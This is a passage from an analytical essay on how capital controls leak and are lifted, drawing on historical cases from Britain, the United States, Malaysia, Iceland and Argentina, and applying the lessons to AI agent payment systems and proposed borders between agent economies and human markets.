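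Large Chilean companies could sell shares in New York or borrow abroad for long enough that the deposit added little to their costs. Small companies depended on local banks, whose loans became more expensive because the deposit kept foreign money out. The effect came and went with the rule, which supports this explanation, but other things changed in Chile in the same years. Firms too small for the stock exchange do not appear in the data, and they may have suffered more or may never have had access to foreign money. The Chilean economy grew fast through most of the period, so the control changed who could invest without choking investment overall.

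### Favours and bribes

Permits are valuable, and officials decide who gets them. If a dollar costs 10 crowns at the bank and 12.50 on the street, a clerk who approves the purchase of $100,000 for a fake import gives the customer a profit of 250,000 crowns. The customer would gladly share it with the clerk. Paying the clerk better does not remove the temptation, because the profit grows with the gap between the two prices, and the gap grows in a crisis.

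Favours are harder to detect than bribes, but share prices sometimes reveal them. In *Cronyism and Capital Controls* (2003), Simon Johnson and Todd Mitton studied Malaysian companies around September 1998, when the government imposed capital controls. Companies with strong ties to the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, gained about $5 billion in market value that month, and Johnson and Mitton attribute roughly a third of the gain to those ties. They conclude that the controls let the government support its friends out of public view. But Mahathir also dismissed his deputy, Anwar Ibrahim, that month, which favoured Mahathir's friends over Anwar's. The share prices therefore show that investors expected favours, but they cannot separate the value of the controls from the value of winning a political fight.

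Malaysia's controls also seem to have given the central bank more freedom, so a control can achieve its official purpose and still enrich the well connected.

### Britain's exchange control

A government also has to pay staff to administer the controls. Britain's exchange controls began at the outbreak of war in 1939 and continued under a 1947 act until 1979. The Treasury made the policy and the Bank of England ran it, appointing commercial banks as authorised dealers that could approve routine payments. The Bank sent them notices setting out what they could approve, and they sent the difficult cases back. Travellers had the foreign currency they bought recorded in the back of their passports.

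When the British government dropped its exchange controls in 1979, about 750 people at the Bank of England were working on them. That was a small number for a country with Britain's trade, because every authorised bank and most large companies had their own exchange control clerks. Those clerks' wages never appeared in the Bank's budget, and nobody seems to have added them up. China's banks also do enforcement work today, and their staff costs likewise fall outside the regulator's budget and seem not to have been totalled. Counting only government salaries therefore understates what controls cost to enforce.

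The clerks had to decide questions that the notices didn't fully cover, such as whether a company's payment to a foreign partner was a trade debt or a disguised loan. Britain's investment dollar pool added to the burden, because a misclassified payment could be worth a large premium. After forty years the Bank of England had staff who knew these cases well, but a government that imposes a control in a crisis has none. Klein made the same point about gates, his term for temporary controls. The staffing cost of a control depends as much on whether trained staff already exist as on the number of forms.

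### The comparison with tax evasion

Defenders of capital controls answer most of these objections by comparing controls to income tax. People evade income tax, collecting it costs money, honest taxpayers spend time on their returns, and some officials take bribes, but the usual response is to improve collection rather than abolish the tax.

A control that lets through a tenth of the money may still achieve most of its purpose, just as a tax that a tenth of people evade still funds schools. China's controls were meant to let its interest rate differ from the American one, and the two rates stayed well apart for years while firms faked trade to evade them. Evasion shows that a control has failed only if it is large enough to defeat the control's aim.

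But a few evaders could undermine a capital control more easily than a tax. When one person evades income tax, the government loses only that person's tax. A firm that finds a cheap way through a capital control can move other people's money too, and a few such firms with enough credit could close the gap between domestic and foreign interest rates for the whole country. Taxes also hold up better under stress, because the gain from evading a 20 per cent tax is 20 per cent of income in good years and bad, while the gain from evading a capital control can rise from 1 per cent to 50 per cent in the weeks before a devaluation.

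A finance minister can compare the revenue from a tax with the cost of collecting it. A control raises no revenue unless it takes the form of a charge, and its benefit is more freedom to set interest rates, a slower run or a safer banking system, none of which has a price. The Chinese authorities probably thought the 2016 checks worth having, with reserves falling by tens of billions of dollars a month. It is less obvious that a country with steady reserves and little interest in setting its own interest rates should accept the equivalent of a 14 per cent tariff to keep the same checks.

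## How controls wear down over time, and how they are lifted

Governments seldom drop capital controls because they have calculated the cost of running them. Britain kept its exchange controls for forty years, and the United States kept a narrower set for about ten. Both leaked long before the governments lifted them. It is harder to say whether the leaks led to that decision, because exchange rates and politicians' aims were changing in the same years.

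### 1958 and the timing of payments

The Bretton Woods treaty protected trade payments, but most of Western Europe restricted them for more than a decade. On 27 December 1958 the British Treasury announced that foreigners could change their pounds into dollars at the official rate from the following Monday, and the other main Western European countries made similar moves. The economic historian Michael Bordo notes that most analysts think the Bretton Woods system worked as intended only from that day. By that measure, it lasted about twelve years, until the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold on 15 August 1971.

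The British change was limited, since residents still needed a valid reason, such as an import or a trip, to buy foreign currency. Before the change, foreigners had sold unwanted pounds at a separate price in Zurich or New York, but it left these parallel markets without a purpose. *1958 Convertibility and Its Consequences*, a history based partly on dealers' records, found that no run on the pound followed. The discount on pounds for delivery in three months shrank from 0.15 to 0.09 per cent, a fall of 40 per cent (the history gives 67 per cent). The history attributes the smaller discount to a busier market, since the risk of a devaluation was as high as before.

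After 1958, however, foreigners could sell pounds as soon as they lost confidence in the currency, and British traders could legally move out of pounds too by changing when they paid and collected. When the pound fell from $2.80 to $2.40 in November 1967, the cost of paying a $280,000 import bill rose from £100,000 to about £116,700. Anyone who expected the devaluation had a reason to pay foreign bills early and collect foreign earnings late. The Bank of England's *Leads and Lags in Overseas Trade*, published in 1961, calls an early settlement a lead and a late one a lag.

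Small shifts add up because trade is so large. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country imports and exports £100 million of goods a week, all priced in foreign currency. If importers pay *a* weeks early and exporters collect *b* weeks late, the reserves lose

*M* · *a* + *X* · *b*,

where *M* and *X* are weekly imports and exports. Two weeks on each side cost £400 million, although trade has not changed. The money comes back later, because an importer who has already paid has nothing left to pay, but by then the central bank may have run out of dollars and devalued.

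Britain's rules limited leads and lags in payments but did not prevent them. Exporters had six months to bring their earnings home, and importers could use bank credit for up to 180 days, because officials wanted traders to have some freedom over their contracts. The Bank of England thought that custom also limited leads and lags, since buyers of tin or rubber could shift payment by two or three weeks at most and contracts for ships fixed the dates in advance. The Bank could not measure the total. Britain's "balancing item", the equivalent of errors and omissions, rose and fell roughly when one would expect leads and lags, but the match was too loose to support a conclusion.

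### Dollars outside America

Meanwhile, banks in London were building up dollar deposits. Suppose a German exporter earns $1 million from an American customer and deposits it with a London bank. The London bank gets a matching balance in New York, which it lends to an Italian firm. American limits on the interest banks could pay did not apply to the London deposit, even though it was in dollars. British exchange control did not stop the business because it aimed to keep residents' money at home, and these dollars belonged to foreigners.

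British officials knew that this money could leave quickly, but they tolerated it because they wanted London to remain a financial centre. The Bank of England argued in a report of the early 1960s that "we cannot be international bankers and refuse to accept money". Much of the offshore market thus grew with the consent of a government that was enforcing strict capital controls.

In July 1963 the American government, worried about dollars leaving the country, proposed an Interest Equalization Tax on Americans who bought foreign securities. It added about 1 per cent a year to the cost of borrowing in New York for most foreigners in rich countries. Canada and less developed countries were exempt. The Bank of England's *The international capital markets of Europe* (1970) shows how fast borrowers moved. New York bond issues subject to the tax fell from $569 million in 1963 to $26 million in 1964,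 while bonds that groups of banks sold in several countries at once rose by slightly more, from $137 million to $696 million.

Much of the money had never been American, so the leakage was less complete than it looks. Before the tax, investors outside the United States, mostly Europeans, had bought up to 75 per cent of the foreign bonds issued in New York. At that share, Americans supplied only about $140 million of the 1963 total. The tax could have stopped nearly all of their lending and still driven the whole business abroad. Barrett, in a 1968 New York Federal Reserve article, likewise described the new market as essentially one in dollar bonds bought by non-American investors.

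American companies also used the offshore market, with their government's encouragement. In 1965 the government issued guidelines asking large corporations to fund more of their foreign investment with money raised abroad, and their European subsidiaries issued some $340 million of bonds by the end of that year. In 1968 the government tightened the guidelines and forbade companies to send money to continental Europe for direct investment, and American borrowing in Europe reached about $2.23 billion. These companies were complying with the controls, so the growth of an offshore market is a poor measure of evasion.

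The market nevertheless weakened controls in other countries. The Bank of England observed that by 1970 it had begun to narrow the differences in monetary conditions between financial centres, which governments had used controls to preserve. When investors turned against the dollar around 1971, Germany made firms that borrowed abroad deposit 40 per cent of the loan in an account that paid no interest, and Switzerland and Japan also restricted inflows. The dollar still lost about a tenth of its value by the end of that year.

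The offshore market began before the tax, but the tax gave it years of business it might not otherwise have won. Bankers arranged a $15 million bond for Autostrade, the Italian motorway company, 17 days before the United States announced the tax, according to EuroWeek's *Mighty Eurobond market celebrates 50th anniversary* (2013). IFR's *The Syndicate, episode three* reports that the chairman of Morgan Guaranty, a New York bank, predicted at once that the tax would send the business to London and take years to repeal.

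The United States ended its controls in 1974, but the Eurobond market did not move back. The SEC Historical Society's *The Imperial SEC?* quotes a speech from that May in which a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission said New York had become "in effect, a domestic securities market" under the restrictions. In 2012, issuers sold some $4 trillion of new Eurobonds.

### Why governments gave them up

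The American controls ended only after the major currencies began to float in 1973, which left Washington without a fixed exchange rate to defend. American officials had also concluded that free capital movement would push Japan and the European surplus countries to let their currencies rise, which years of negotiation had failed to achieve. Leakage alone does not explain why the controls ended, because borrowers had already left New York by the mid-1960s, and the government tightened the controls in 1965 and again in 1968.

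Leakage still contributed indirectly to this. Early payments, offshore deposits and rapid movements of money between currencies had made fixed rates expensive to defend, and the collapse of those rates removed a main reason for controls. Nobody can say how long fixed rates would have lasted without the leaks, because the United States also had a large trade problem and by the late 1960s owed foreign governments more dollars than its gold could cover.

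Politics mattered more in Britain. Margaret Thatcher's government, which believed strongly in free markets, took office in May 1979, relaxed the controls in June and July, and abolished almost all of them in October. North Sea oil had strengthened the pound, so officials had little fear of a run on it. The controls were still limiting investment abroad when they ended, since British pension funds and insurers bought foreign shares heavily once they could.

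The foreword to Forrest Capie's 2002 book on capital controls suggests that Britain's lasted so long partly because controls create a group of people who benefit from them and resist abolition. On this view, a control can outlive its usefulness as easily as it can lose force while still useful, so its age is poor evidence of whether it works.

In France, evasion made controls on capital outflows look unfair, even though they still bound most people. The controls were fairly effective in the 1970s, when the interest rate on francs outside the country was at times 5 percentage points above the rate inside. President Mitterrand's government tightened them in the early 1980s, but came to see that middle-class savers bore the burden while richer people found ways out. It lifted most of the controls between 1984 and 1986 and the rest by 1990.

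### Where controls held longer

Malaysia fixed the ringgit at 3.80 to the dollar the day after it imposed its controls in September 1998. Speculators had been borrowing ringgit in Singapore and selling them, but the government required offshore ringgit to be returned to Malaysia, so nobody outside the country could easily borrow any. *Capital Controls in Times of Crisis* (Bhargava, Bouis and colleagues, 2023) concludes from earlier research that the controls eliminated the offshore ringgit market and had modest success in speeding the recovery.

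Iceland had to keep adding rules to its capital controls. Its three big banks failed in October 2008, and in November the government locked foreigners' existing investments into accounts in the national currency, the krona. The krona was cheaper abroad than at home, so foreign customers could buy kronur there and use them to pay Icelandic exporters, which brought no euros into Iceland. Officials responded by restricting the use of the krona in cross-border payments. They also made foreign investors put their proceeds back into certain local assets. The controls lasted more than eight years.

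China already had broad capital controls when the Asian financial crisis began in 1997. They shielded the country from part of the shock, and the government slowed its plans to open up. The government itself later created the controls' main weakness, the offshore yuan market in Hong Kong.

The table sets these three countries beside three whose controls leaked more. Its entries are rough judgements.

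| Case | Coverage | Gain from evasion | Trade relative to output | State capacity | Offshore market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1963–74 | Narrow, then wider | About 1 point a year at first | Low | Strong | Large and growing |
| Britain, 1958–67 | Broad for residents only | Very high before devaluation | Medium | Strong | Large |
| Argentina, 2001–03 | Broad, with a gap for shares | Very high | Low | Weak | Shares in New York |
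| Malaysia, 1998–99 | Broad for foreigners' share and bond money | Low after the peg | Very high | Strong | Closed |
| Iceland, 2008–17 | Very broad | High, then falling | High | Strong | Small and shrinking |
| China, since the 1990s | Broad | A few points in most years | Medium | Strong | Limited; larger after 2010 |

Trade openness explains the least. Malaysia's controls worked even though its imports and exports came to about twice its annual output, while the United States traded little for its size and lost its foreign bond market within a year. But Malaysia's strictest rules lasted only about twelve months, so traders may not have had time to learn how to evade them with false invoices.

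State capacity helps controls last, but the British and American controls wore down despite it. How long controls last tracks access to offshore markets more closely. In Argentina, investors could get around the controls by buying local shares with pesos, swapping them for certificates that traded in New York, and selling those for dollars. Many paid a large premium to do this. Malaysia and Iceland, by contrast, closed or froze the markets where people could trade their currencies freely.

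Differences in how much people could gain from evasion fit these cases equally well. The ringgit had lost about a third of its value and the krona nearly half before controls were imposed, so savers had already suffered much of the loss they feared. Britain before 1967 and Argentina in 2001 were defending exchange rates that many people expected to collapse. The six cases cannot separate the two explanations, because Malaysia and Iceland had both currencies that had already fallen and restricted offshore markets.

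### Controls in larger samples

Bhargava and colleagues looked at 27 countries that went through 63 crises between 1995 and 2017. They separated controls that were in place a year before a crisis from those that a government added in response. Fourteen of the countries changed their controls in response to a crisis, in 24 crises overall. In eight of those, the only change made it easier for foreign money to come in.

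Older controls seem to have protected countries. In countries with fewer restrictions than the median, a crisis cut net inflows from foreigners by 13.3 percentage points of GDP in the short run, while in more restricted countries it made no measurable difference. But restricted countries received about 8.5 points less foreign money in normal times, so part of the protection may be that there was less money to leave. A few small countries with huge banks, such as Iceland and Cyprus, may also account for much of the size of these effects.

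The study found no sign that controls added during a crisis kept money in. Werning's objection to comparing gates applies here too, because governments impose such controls when money is already pouring out. Bhargava and colleagues tried to correct for this by predicting when governments would act, but their predictions were unreliable. They also found that government credit ratings were lower after a country introduced outflow controls, though the link faded after about a year. Governments usually presented the controls as temporary, but many stayed in force long after the crisis.

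*Effectiveness of Capital Outflow Restrictions* (Saborowski, Sanya and colleagues, 2014) finds that, in 37 emerging economies from 1995 to 2010, tightening controls reduced net outflows if the country had at least one of a strong economy, good institutions or fairly comprehensive existing controls. In countries with none of these, tightening failed because foreigners stopped bringing money in. The result for existing controls agrees with the finding about older controls, and it suggests that a new rule works better when it closes a gap in an existing system.

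Pasricha, Falagiarda and colleagues (2015), in *Domestic and Multilateral Effects of Capital Controls in Emerging Markets*, measured smaller adjustments. They dated 754 policy changes in 17 emerging economies from 2001 to 2011. India alone made 147 of them, yet its score on the Chinn-Ito index did not change. Because governments react to events, the model let controls, capital flows, exchange rates and interest rates affect one another from one quarter to the next.

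The effects were small. Before 2008, tighter rules on inflows reduced the money foreigners brought in, but residents also sent less abroad, so the net flow hardly changed. From 2008 neither flow fell, perhaps because interest rates in rich countries were so low that investors kept seeking better returns elsewhere. Pasricha and colleagues found that the rules gave central banks a little more freedom over interest rates, though in the later years this came with a stronger currency.

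This is some evidence that controls lost force over the decade, but the study estimates the average effect of adding one rule, and a country's whole system of controls may have a larger effect. Some governments were also easing controls while foreign money was pouring in. In 2007, only five of the ten countries that changed their inflow rules tightened more often than they eased. The data leave out money moved through false invoices, and counting it could only make the controls look weaker.

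### Taking controls off

The usual advice is to repair the government's budget and the banks first, then lift controls on long-term investment, and lift those on short-term money last. This order makes it less likely that people will rush to move their money abroad once they can. It helps less when a government imposed controls in a panic, because savers who wanted to move their money out then may still want to.

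Suppose, with invented figures, that the country with the crown has $15 billion of reserves. Foreigners hold $10 billion worth of trapped crowns, and residents have $60 billion worth of savings. If foreigners withdraw all their money and residents send a tenth of their savings abroad, the central bank needs $16 billion, which is $1 billion more than it has. Anyone who works this out will try to move their money out before the others do.

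The central bank can reduce the danger by buying out some of the foreigners before it opens the border. They bid for early exit in an auction, and the bank pays $4.5 billion for crowns worth $6 billion at the official rate. That leaves it with $10.5 billion to meet possible claims of $10 billion. The bank gains the $1.5 billion discount, and the auction also removes the foreigners who were most eager to leave.

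Before lifting controls, officials can compare trapped balances with reserves, and the free-market price of the currency with the official one. A wide gap between the two prices means that people still want to move their money out. It is a better sign if foreigners are voluntarily bringing in new money.

| Country | Controls in force | Released early | Released late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | November 2008 to March 2017 | Foreigners' claims, at a discount | Residents' savings; the last offshore kronur in 2019 |
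| Cyprus | March 2013 to April 2015 | Payments within the country | Transfers abroad |
| Greece | June 2015 to September 2019 | New cash deposits | Transfers abroad |
| Argentina | September 2019 to April 2025, for individuals | Individuals' purchases of dollars | Companies' old profits |

Iceland dealt with foreigners first. Auctions from 2011 let some holders of offshore kronur leave at a poor exchange rate. In 2015 the government gave the failed banks' creditors a choice between a 39 per cent tax on the banks' assets and an agreed contribution to the state, and they chose the contribution. In a June 2016 auction, the central bank offered euros at 190 kronur each, when the market rate was about 140, and many large investors refused. In March 2017 the government lifted most of the controls on residents and offered the remaining holders 137.5 kronur per euro. The krona fell by a few per cent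 and no run followed.

Investors who refused in 2016 therefore got a much better price nine months later. The offer was generous because tourism had filled the central bank's reserves and the government wanted to finish lifting the controls. But a government that improves its offer to investors who hold out will find its next auction harder. Baldursson and Portes, two economists whom Bhargava and colleagues cite, defend the long wait. They argue that lifting the controls before the creditors had settled would have risked another currency crisis, at a far higher cost than keeping them.

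Iceland also guarded against a new surge of foreign money. From June 2016, investors who put money into certain krona bonds and deposits had to set aside 40 per cent of it for a year without interest, a requirement like Chile's. The central bank cut the share to zero in March 2019.

Cyprus used the euro, so it had no currency of its own to defend. Savers feared that a euro in a Cypriot bank would become worth less than a euro elsewhere, and large depositors did lose money when the government restructured the two biggest banks in March 2013. The banks stayed shut for 11 working days, and the government then capped cash withdrawals and transfers at home and abroad. It raised the limits in steps, freed domestic payments in May 2014 and removed the last limits on transfers abroad in April 2015. The controls probably ended this quickly because the losses were settled early. Once depositors knew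 how much they had lost, they had less reason to withdraw the rest of their money.

Greece took more than twice as long to lift its controls. In June 2015 talks with its lenders broke down, and the European Central Bank stopped increasing its emergency loans to Greek banks. The government shut the banks for three weeks and limited withdrawals to €60 a day. From July 2016 people who deposited new cash could withdraw all of it, which gave them a reason to return banknotes they had kept at home. Limits on cash ended in October 2018, soon after the last bailout ended, and limits on transfers abroad ended a year later. Money did not rush out of either country, but both could rely on the euro area's central bank, which countries outside the euro area cannot.

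Argentina has repeatedly lifted and reimposed capital controls. President Macri removed one set in December 2015, then brought controls back in September 2019 as the peso collapsed. In April 2025, President Milei's government let individuals buy dollars freely again, supported by a $20 billion IMF loan, and allowed the peso to move within a band. Companies could transfer profits out of the country if they were earned from 2025 onwards, but older profits had to stay. The street price of the dollar, which had been well above the official price, fell close to it.

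Argentina freed households from its controls early, but they were a large source of demand for dollars, buying several billion in some months. In September 2025 Milei's party lost a provincial election badly. Investors sold pesos, and the central bank spent $1.1 billion in three days to keep the exchange rate within its band. It then barred people who bought dollars at the official rate from reselling them through the securities market for 90 days. The United States Treasury bought pesos and agreed to a $20 billion currency swap. Pressure eased when Milei's party won the national vote in October, and from January 2026 the limits of the band moved with inflation. The government had not reduced the demand for dollars before it opened the market, so holding the band depended on borrowed money and an election.

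### Dollars that stay

Habit makes such demand hard to reduce. Hofmann and colleagues, whose study compares stablecoins with dollar deposits, also measured how long a country's savers stay in foreign currency after a shock. In data for 153 economies, a country whose share of foreign-currency deposits is above its own usual level keeps about 83 per cent of the excess a year later. After *n* years, the remaining gap is

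*gap*ₙ = 0.83ⁿ × *gap*₀.

If a crisis raises the share by 20 percentage points, about 8 points of the increase remain after five years. The increase fades at about the same rate in rich and poorer countries, and that rate has not changed noticeably since 2000.

Even this may be too optimistic for a country that has had very high inflation. Hofmann and colleagues followed countries that had brought their five-year average inflation back below 100 per cent. Savers there held about half their deposits in foreign currency, both at that point and four years later. When the threshold was 5 per cent instead, the share was lower but also did not fall. The results are compatible if a period of severe inflation also raises the foreign-currency share to which a country's savers return.

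Bhargava and colleagues found a similar pattern in capital flows. During crises, residents of Asian emerging economies cut the money they sent abroad by almost half, while residents of Latin American ones kept sending enough to add to the pressure. Latin American savers may have learned from frequent past crises to keep money in safer countries. Stablecoins give them a new offshore market, and Hofmann and colleagues find that flows into stablecoins are also persistent, though the records begin only in 2017.

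## Which lessons carry over to AI agents and which do not

AI agents pay one another on public blockchains with the same dollar stablecoins that savers use as an offshore market. They usually do so through x402, a set of technical rules that the crypto exchange Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare launched in May 2025. An agent asks a website for something that costs money, such as a search of a database. The website replies with its price, and the agent signs a payment from its digital wallet. A company called a facilitator then records the payment on a blockchain and covers the transaction fee, without anyone reviewing the purchase first.

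Hodge (2026) lists three other standards in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the crypto-tracing company TRM Labs. Google's AP2 provides proof that a user authorised an agent's purchase. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe built ACP so that people can buy from shops inside a conversation with an AI assistant. Stripe and the blockchain firm Tempo built the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which software uses to buy data and computing.

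The card networks want agents to use the cards people already have. Under Mastercard's plan, a shopping agent carries a stand-in number for the customer's chosen card, so the customer keeps the card's rewards, according to the payments news site PYMNTS (*Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce*, 2026). Mastercard has since formed partnerships with OpenAI and the Chinese company Tencent (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce*, 2026). Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October and expected the number to double within months (PYMNTS, *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce*, 2026). But Hobart-Williams reported after Visa's earnings call that month that purchases were still few (*Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, 2026).

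### Small sums and doubtful counts

Unlike card payments, x402 payments appear on public ledgers, so outsiders can count them. Three publications besides Hodge's report totals: Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

| Count | Period and coverage | Payments | Value | Average payment |
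|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | May 2025 to about spring 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million, adjusted | 14 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026, Base blockchain | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 days in summer 2026, Base | 11.6 million | $0.64 million | 5 cents |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026, three blockchains | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |

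Ling and colleagues traced this money from wallet to wallet and grouped the wallets that shared a source of funds. In 21 per cent of payments, which carried 54 per cent of the value, the buyer and seller were the same wallet or the money stayed within a closed circle of wallets. Another 64 per cent of payments were between wallets in a linked group. Some of these may be legitimate, because a company that manages wallets for its customers also funds them from one account. At most $20.3 million could be independent trade, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a named service in the main public catalogue.

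Hodge removed payments that did not look like commerce, which left $25.6 million, and estimated that agents had made 0.6 to 7.5 per cent of it, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million in sixteen months. The lower figure depends on a strict test that probably misses agents that buy the same thing repeatedly, because ordinary scheduled programs do that too. MPP is smaller, having settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks, according to Visa.

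These results are a reason for caution about the more excited reports. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a Chainalysis count of more than 138 million payments on Base. That is barely above the total Ling and colleagues had counted by June, but Jin and colleagues found 11.6 million payments in a single month that summer, so the counts must differ in their dates or definitions. More important, interested parties can inflate the number of payments more cheaply than any other figure.

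Nobody knows how much agents spend in total. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) notes that there are no comparable worldwide data on the tasks people delegate to AI or on the payments that protocols settle.

### Budgets but no exchange controls

No sizeable agent market seems to limit conversion into ordinary money. Hodge found that 99.6 per cent of the value paid through x402 was in USD Coin, which holders can sell for dollars on a large crypto exchange. Money that agents earn can therefore leave the agent economy as easily as it entered.

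The new standards do limit spending. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) explain in an IMF staff note, *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, that an AP2 user signs a digital mandate stating what an agent may buy, up to what sum and on what conditions. According to the blockchain data company Dune, an MPP user can set a limit at the start of a session, and the agent then makes many tiny payments against it. Some crypto wallets can cap spending or restrict payments to listed recipients. The owner sets these limits and can raise them, so they protect the owner from the agent but do not separate agent economies from human markets.

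### Where to put the border

Tomašev and colleagues propose a separate agent currency, which would put the border between two kinds of money. They expect the right degree of separation to vary by sector, with agents in riskier fields perhaps going through a sealed test market first. Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* builds on their idea of permeability and divides the border into six gates: law, finance, digital services, physical infrastructure, scarce resources such as computing power, and work. One suggested rule for the financial gate would let an agent that can create and direct other agents make ordinary payments, but would deny it credit and share trading unless a verified human also signed. This resembles the distinction between current and capital transactions, although Donnat's concern is with agents that accumulate assets.

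The card networks don't need a separate currency because they want agents to spend their owners' ordinary money through existing accounts, which would also bring the networks fees. There is also a public-interest case for this arrangement. Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, points out that a few large firms carry most payments and can see and block them. A government could therefore cut off a dangerous agent without finding the computer it runs on. Denton suggests registering the wallets that agents control and capping what they can spend, while leaving people's own accounts alone. This would in effect put a border around each agent's account. *AESP* (2026) proposes a payment protocol based on a similar view, in which agents would act for a person who keeps control of the money, and any payment outside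 that person's stated policy would wait for approval.

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes independent agents that create their own identities on a blockchain, hold their own money and buy computing power with their earnings. Smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that release a payment once set conditions are met, would replace courts. The agents would have a separate financial system, but nobody would control what moves in or out of it. Xu argues that people cannot supervise millions of agents by hand, and that an agent cannot open a bank account because it has no legal identity.

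Cost is Xu's best argument. Payment processors commonly charge about 30 cents plus a percentage, which rules out a payment of a tenth of a cent, and Visa agrees that traditional payments struggle with such sums. But a system that settles payments this small cheaply could still have controls, such as requiring every wallet to have a known owner.

### Sales that nobody can price

Fake trade between mainland China and Hong Kong clustered in goods that customs could not easily price. Agents sell analysis, advice and computing, much of which is just as hard to price. Suppose holders of agent credit can convert it into ordinary money only for approved purposes, such as cashing in earnings from sales. Someone who wants to get credit out can have one agent buy a worthless report from another, then convert the payment as the seller's income. The same person can own both agents, so the scheme needs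 no partner abroad, and there is no shipment to fake.

Fake sales cost very little on x402. Ling and colleagues calculate that all 136.7 million payments in their census could be reproduced for about $355,583 in blockchain fees, or a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators pay those fees. There was no control to evade, however, and the researchers think rewards for activity explain the artificial payments. The census is therefore good evidence that agents' owners can fake sales, but not that anyone has done so to get around a control.

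Some of the usual tests for fraud would also work badly. Honest agents pay at machine speed, often at regular intervals and in identical sums, so unusual timing or digits reveal little. Mirror statistics would be useless because the buyer and seller share a single ledger entry, which leaves no separate records to compare.

That shared ledger also lets inspectors see where the money came from and where it went next, which customs never could. The grouping method that Ling and colleagues used would probably catch an owner selling to itself if the owner funded both wallets from one source. It would miss strangers who settled the other half of their bargain through ordinary bank accounts, as informal currency dealers do. Many agent services are also easier to price than gemstones. If a website charges thousands of buyers a tenth of a cent for the same search, that sets a reference price, so a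 gateway could convert earnings from such sales freely and check only sales of one-off reports.

### A thousand wallets, one owner

People in China get around the annual foreign-exchange allowance by borrowing one another's quotas, but they first have to find helpers they trust. The owner of an AI agent needs no helpers, because they can open a thousand wallets in an afternoon and control them all. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registered agent identities in August 2026. The blockchain with 62 per cent of them had about one customer review for every twenty identities, which suggests that most identities there had done little or no business.

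A limit per wallet would therefore have little effect. A limit on the person or firm behind the wallets could be more effective. If a gateway checks an identity document before it converts anything, it can add up all of one owner's conversions, however many agents that owner runs. An owner who wants to exceed the limit then has to use other people's allowances and trust those people, as in China. Registration would have to be compulsory, because Hodge finds that most participants do not use the voluntary registers.

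### Owners without an address

Many capital controls depend on residence. Officials could apply South Africa's financial rand to foreign investors because they knew who was foreign. An agent may run on a rented server in one country for an owner in another, and the owner can move it in minutes. Some agents may have no traceable owner. Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson call these agents "untethered", according to Broughel's *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*. Many hobbyists now run open-source agents at home. Other agents lose their owners when their builders die, or belong on paper to a shell company not worth suing.

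A rule on converting agent credit does not need to establish anyone's residence, because the border lies between credit and dollars. Anyone converting between them has to use a gateway run by a firm with an address. Denton makes a similar argument about the businesses that exchange crypto for ordinary money. Residence matters more for punishment, because a gateway can turn away an anonymous owner but cannot fine one. Cowen and Pearson ask whether making untethered agents hold capital would help to govern them, which would at least give a regulator something to confiscate.

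### Rules inside the money

The issuer of agent credit can write a rule into the credit itself, whereas a customs officer can inspect only what passes the border post. The program that keeps the ledger could reject transfers to unregistered wallets, hold large conversions for a day, or stop all conversion once the hourly total reached a ceiling. The rule would apply to every transfer, without relying on clerks who could be bribed to ignore it.

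Automatic checks might also spare honest traders some of the delay and paperwork that make capital controls burdensome, but how much is unknown. *AESP* notes that no earlier work had measured the delays and false alarms caused by enforcing human control over every agent's payments.

But the program can check only what is on the ledger, such as the payer, the recipient and the sum. It can't check whether a report was worth its price. An owner can sell the secret key to a wallet, and the credit then changes hands without any transfer for the program to reject. Investors could also pool credit in one approved wallet and trade claims on the pool elsewhere, much as Argentines swapped local shares for certificates they could sell in New York.

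People would still have to write the rules and decide when to change them, so lobbying and favours could return. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that a badly designed emergency stop can become a single point of failure and give attackers another way to halt payments.

### A border with no government behind it

Governments that imposed capital controls had courts, bank licences and central bank reserves, while a firm that issued agent credit would have its terms of service and any dollars it had set aside. Users who disliked its rules could trade in stablecoins elsewhere, as foreign borrowers left New York within about a year of the American tax on their bonds. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the permeability between agent economies and human markets depends on many people's choices, and Donnat explains why those choices tend towards openness. Firms compete by giving their agents more freedom,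 institutions face similar pressure to open up, and each step can look harmless by itself.

The most damaging difference between the two borders is probably that agents already have the equivalent of an offshore market, so any restricted credit will have to compete with it from the day it launches. Capital controls seem to have lasted longer where governments closed or froze the offshore market in their currency.

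Governments could supply the missing authority and would have few firms to watch. Almost all x402 value is in one company's stablecoin, and Ling and colleagues found a single dominant facilitator on each of the two blockchains they studied. A regulator could require the stablecoin issuer and the facilitators to deal only with registered wallets. But studies have not found that ordinary capital controls reduce stablecoin use, and agents could switch to a smaller token or send payments without a facilitator. A large platform might do better within its own market, where it can set the currency and the rules as long as agents want what is sold there.

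### Crises instead of exchange rates

Most governments that imposed capital controls did so to protect an exchange rate, an interest rate or their reserves. But the main reason to limit flows between an agent economy and human markets is to keep a crash among agents from spreading to everyone else. The closest precedent is the argument that foreign debt should be taxed because one borrower's failure harms others.

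A barrier against a crash may be easier to maintain for agent economies than for countries, because it might have to hold for hours rather than years. It also does not have to be tight. If a delay at the gateway stops most of the money, people have time to find out what went wrong. A border that protects equal grants of agent credit has to be much tighter, because even a slow leak would gradually undo the equality.

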